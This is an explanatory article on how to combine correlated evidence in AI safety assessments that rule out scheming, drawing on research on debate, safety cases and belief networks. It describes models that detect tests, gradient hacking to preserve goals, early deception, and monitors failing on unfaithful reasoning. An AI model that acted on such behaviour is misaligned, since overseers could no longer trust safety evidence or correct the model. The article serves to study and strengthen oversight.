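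Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways the assessment can fail. In an output-level failure, a study is wrong. For example, an agent might save its test in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model can see from the name that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Training can make such mistakes harder to find because agents learn to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

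In an aggregation-level failure, each study's uncertainty estimate is correct, but the assessment combines the estimates incorrectly. Checking each study separately can't catch this, because the mistake isn't in any of them. The mistake is usually to treat the studies as independent when they are likely to be wrong together.

Errors can be correlated across studies. The agents may have the same weights and training data, and agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and the research process gives studies common methods, concepts and assumptions.

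Using different AI models only partly helps. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) borrows an idea from data storage, where engineers keep copies of a file on machines with separate power supplies so that one failure can't destroy them all. By the same reasoning, different models that judge the same faulty evidence can all fail together, and debating each other doesn't remove the fault.

### Ten studies and one assumption

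Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find no scheming and all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. They give no numbers, but some are easy to add.

Suppose a safety assessment draws on ten studies, each with a 10% chance of misleading. Their errors might be independent, or all ten studies might rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, so that they are either all sound or all misleading. A reviewer who read only one study would see the same 10% risk in both cases. The chance that the assessment is wrong depends on whether the errors are independent and on how many sound studies the assessment needs.

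| What the assessment needs | Independent errors | One shared assumption | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one sound study | 1 in 10 billion | 10% | 10% |
| At least six sound studies | 0.16% | 10% | 20% |
| Ten sound studies | 65% | 10% | 100% |

The first row applies to ten tests that would each expose a scheming model if they worked. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does the same calculation for ten safety techniques. Using all ten makes a disaster extremely unlikely if they fail independently, but is no safer than using one if they always fail together.

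The last row applies to ten studies that each rule out a different danger. The shared assumption lowers the risk in this case, because the errors all happen together. As with the 20 subclaims that all had to be true, the worst case is that errors never coincide. The cautious assumption therefore depends on how the argument uses the evidence, and an assessor can't be cautious simply by assuming that errors are strongly correlated.

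For the first row, suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and that a harmless model would pass every test. After ten passes, that probability falls to about 1 in 40 billion if the errors are independent. With the shared assumption, it falls only to 2.4%, the same as after a single test.

### Dependence that no pair reveals

Comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal every correlation among them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that three or more studies can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent.

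Suppose a developer has three tests for scheming, A, B and C. Each uses one of two versions of some software, chosen by a coin toss. Three studies then compare the results of A and B, B and C, and A and C. Agreement between two tests is reassuring only if their versions differ, because tests with the same version have the same blind spot. There are four possible patterns of matching versions, each with a 25% chance.

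| A and B differ | B and C differ | A and C differ | Informative studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

The third fact is the exclusive-or of the first two, so it is true when exactly one of them is true. Each study is informative half the time, and any two are independent, so both are uninformative 25% of the time. But whether two of the studies are informative determines whether the third is. All three are therefore uninformative 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected if all three were independent.

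Comparing every group of studies would reveal the pattern, but a hundred studies form about 10³⁰ groups. The assessor would also need many repetitions to see how often the studies fail together, but a safety assessment happens only once. It is much easier to find out which version each test used, and an assessor who knows to ask will see the problem immediately.

### Can debate combine the evidence?

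Bowkis and colleagues claim that existing oversight protocols can't recombine the answers to subtasks when those answers are probabilities with correlated errors. They point out that debate divides a claim into the parts of a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if the parts are true.

This is too sweeping a description of prover-estimator debate. Its estimator gives a probability for every combination of subclaims, so it can represent ten studies that are either all right or all wrong, or the pattern in the three comparisons. Its stability condition also allows for errors that coincide.

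However, the protocol doesn't ensure that the estimator gets the dependence right. Suppose it treats the three comparisons as independent and gives an 87.5% chance that at least one is informative, when the right figure is 75%. The prover says the estimate is too high and divides the claim into the three comparisons. The estimator's probabilities for the combinations are consistent with its 87.5%, so the prover gains nothing on average from that check. The prover also gains nothing by pursuing any one comparison, because each is informative half the time, as the estimator predicts.

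The prover could do better if it could identify the informative comparisons each time, and the protocol's guarantee for honest provers assumes that they can answer every subclaim. The prover could also make "all three tests use the same version" a subclaim and let a person judge it. Judging it is easy with three version numbers, but much harder when the dependence involves a hundred long studies. So the claim by Bowkis and colleagues seems right for the case they care about, in which nobody knows which studies are misleading.

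The second difficulty Bowkis and colleagues raise is that some subtasks remain hard to judge. For example, a person might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree. Dividing the assessment still helps if judging these subtasks is easier than judging the whole, but the researchers regard that as an open question.

### Adding up doubts

Safety engineers have been combining uncertain evidence for longer. They often write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

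Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves. They worked through part of a cyberattack safety case, which claims that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring has one day to detect the attack, staff have five days to update the safety case, and the developer has one more day to shut the model down. As with the separate budgets for Ana's flight, hotel and meeting room, if each stage stays within its limit, the whole response does too.

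The argument has seven parts, including the assumptions that link the claims to the evidence, and all seven have to hold. Barrett and colleagues compared two ways to calculate overall confidence in the argument. The product method multiplies the probabilities that each part holds. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from one. By either method, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% overall. The results diverge when the evidence is less certain. In one illustration, the product method gave about 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero.

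The product method assumes that the parts are independent, which is doubtful here because the same budget and staff may support all three stages. The sum of doubts doesn't need this assumption, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. The chance that at least one part is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the parts are related. Subtracting that sum from one therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance that every part is right, but this minimum is often too low to be useful. For ten studies that must all be sound, each with a 10% chance of being misleading, it is zero.

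Both methods also penalise detail, because each added claim brings some doubt. A thorough argument can therefore score lower than a vague one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the approach, allow assessors to adjust the result by hand, but this makes it more subjective. They also advise using such calculations mainly for less critical systems.

### Drawing the dependence

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing another tool from safety cases, the Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram where each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

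In another version of the ten-study example, the shared assumption has only a 1% chance of being false. If it is false, every study misleads. If it is true, each study independently has a 9.1% chance of misleading, so the overall chance for each study is still 10%. A network with arrows from the assumption to all ten studies gives a 1% chance that they all mislead, which is a hundred million times the figure for independent errors. The network also shows the developer where to do more work, because adding more studies that rely on the assumption can't bring the risk below 1%.

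It can do this only if somebody has thought of the assumption and estimated how likely it is to be false. Without that node, the network gives 1 in 10 billion again. Similarly, an assessor who drew arrows only between studies that tend to fail in pairs would draw none among the three comparisons, so the diagram has to include the software versions.

The tables can also become very large. A study that depends on ten assumptions, each true or false, needs 1,024 probabilities. A shortcut called noisy-OR gives each false assumption a separate chance of making the study mislead, so it needs only about ten. But it can't describe a comparison that misleads only when two versions match, since neither version is a problem by itself.

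The right diagram may also change between models. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model influences its own training to preserve its goals. If a new model learns to do this, every study that had ruled it out could fail at once.

Engineers already use these networks for narrower systems. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) attaches them to the points in a safety argument where evidence supports a claim. One of its networks estimates whether a system's training data is suitable, including how completely it covers safety-relevant situations. The method starts from an analysis of known hazards, which is harder to do for a general-purpose AI model because people may use it in ways its developer never considered.

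### Fewer studies, or better protocols

Another proposal is to reduce the amount of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest what they call compactification, in which an agent produces a few new research results that capture the lessons of a large body of work, and people check those. To score these results, a separate agent reads only them and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. An assessor could also ask an agent to pick out the most important papers, but would then have to trust its choice.

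This score measures how well the new results match the old ones, not whether the old ones were right. If all ten papers depend on a false theory, a short paper based on the same theory could predict their conclusions almost perfectly. Studies that share a mistake should be especially easy to condense. Condensing them might still help by drawing the reviewers' attention to the theory, which they could miss across ten separate papers. But if the agent leaves out the software versions, the reviewers will lack the information they need to find the problem.

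Bowkis and colleagues also call for new protocols that handle correlated evidence, and suggest testing them on problems with known answers. Some of these problems would be easy for an expert to judge but hard for the non-experts taking part, and others would come from research completed after the agents' training data ended. Researchers could also test how well agents predict sets of correlated events. All of this assumes that an agent or protocol that does well on these tests will also do well on questions about scheming, where nobody can check the answer.

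### How developers assemble the evidence

Developers have begun to adopt safety cases, though so far in a less ambitious form than these proposals describe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for these practices.

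OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards that block misuse. How much each layer adds depends on whether the others would fail in the same situation. For example, a test and a monitor that both read a model's written reasoning could fail together if that reasoning wasn't faithful.

Dung and Mai tried to map such overlaps by comparing seven alignment methods with seven conditions that might make them fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels shared five weaknesses, including early deception by the model. Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, shared only one clear weakness, which was that a model might generalise dangerously from its training. Dung and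 Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own judgement of each method. But it gives a developer a reason to prefer a somewhat less reliable method if it fails in different situations from the developer's other methods.

Outside reviewers may reduce the correlation between errors that comes from people. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't inclined to confirm that the system was safe. But if all four organisations relied on the same faulty logs, their agreement would be weak evidence.

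Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have been writing safety cases. One proposal includes a separate case for pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. They think this overlooks how the stages of development affect each other. They also argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this by covering training, but separate cases can still conflict. Barrett and colleagues therefore use a checklist to ask developers whether the assumptions in different safety cases are compatible. This could reveal that the case for training relies on staff who are assigned to other work in the case for release, if both cases mention them.
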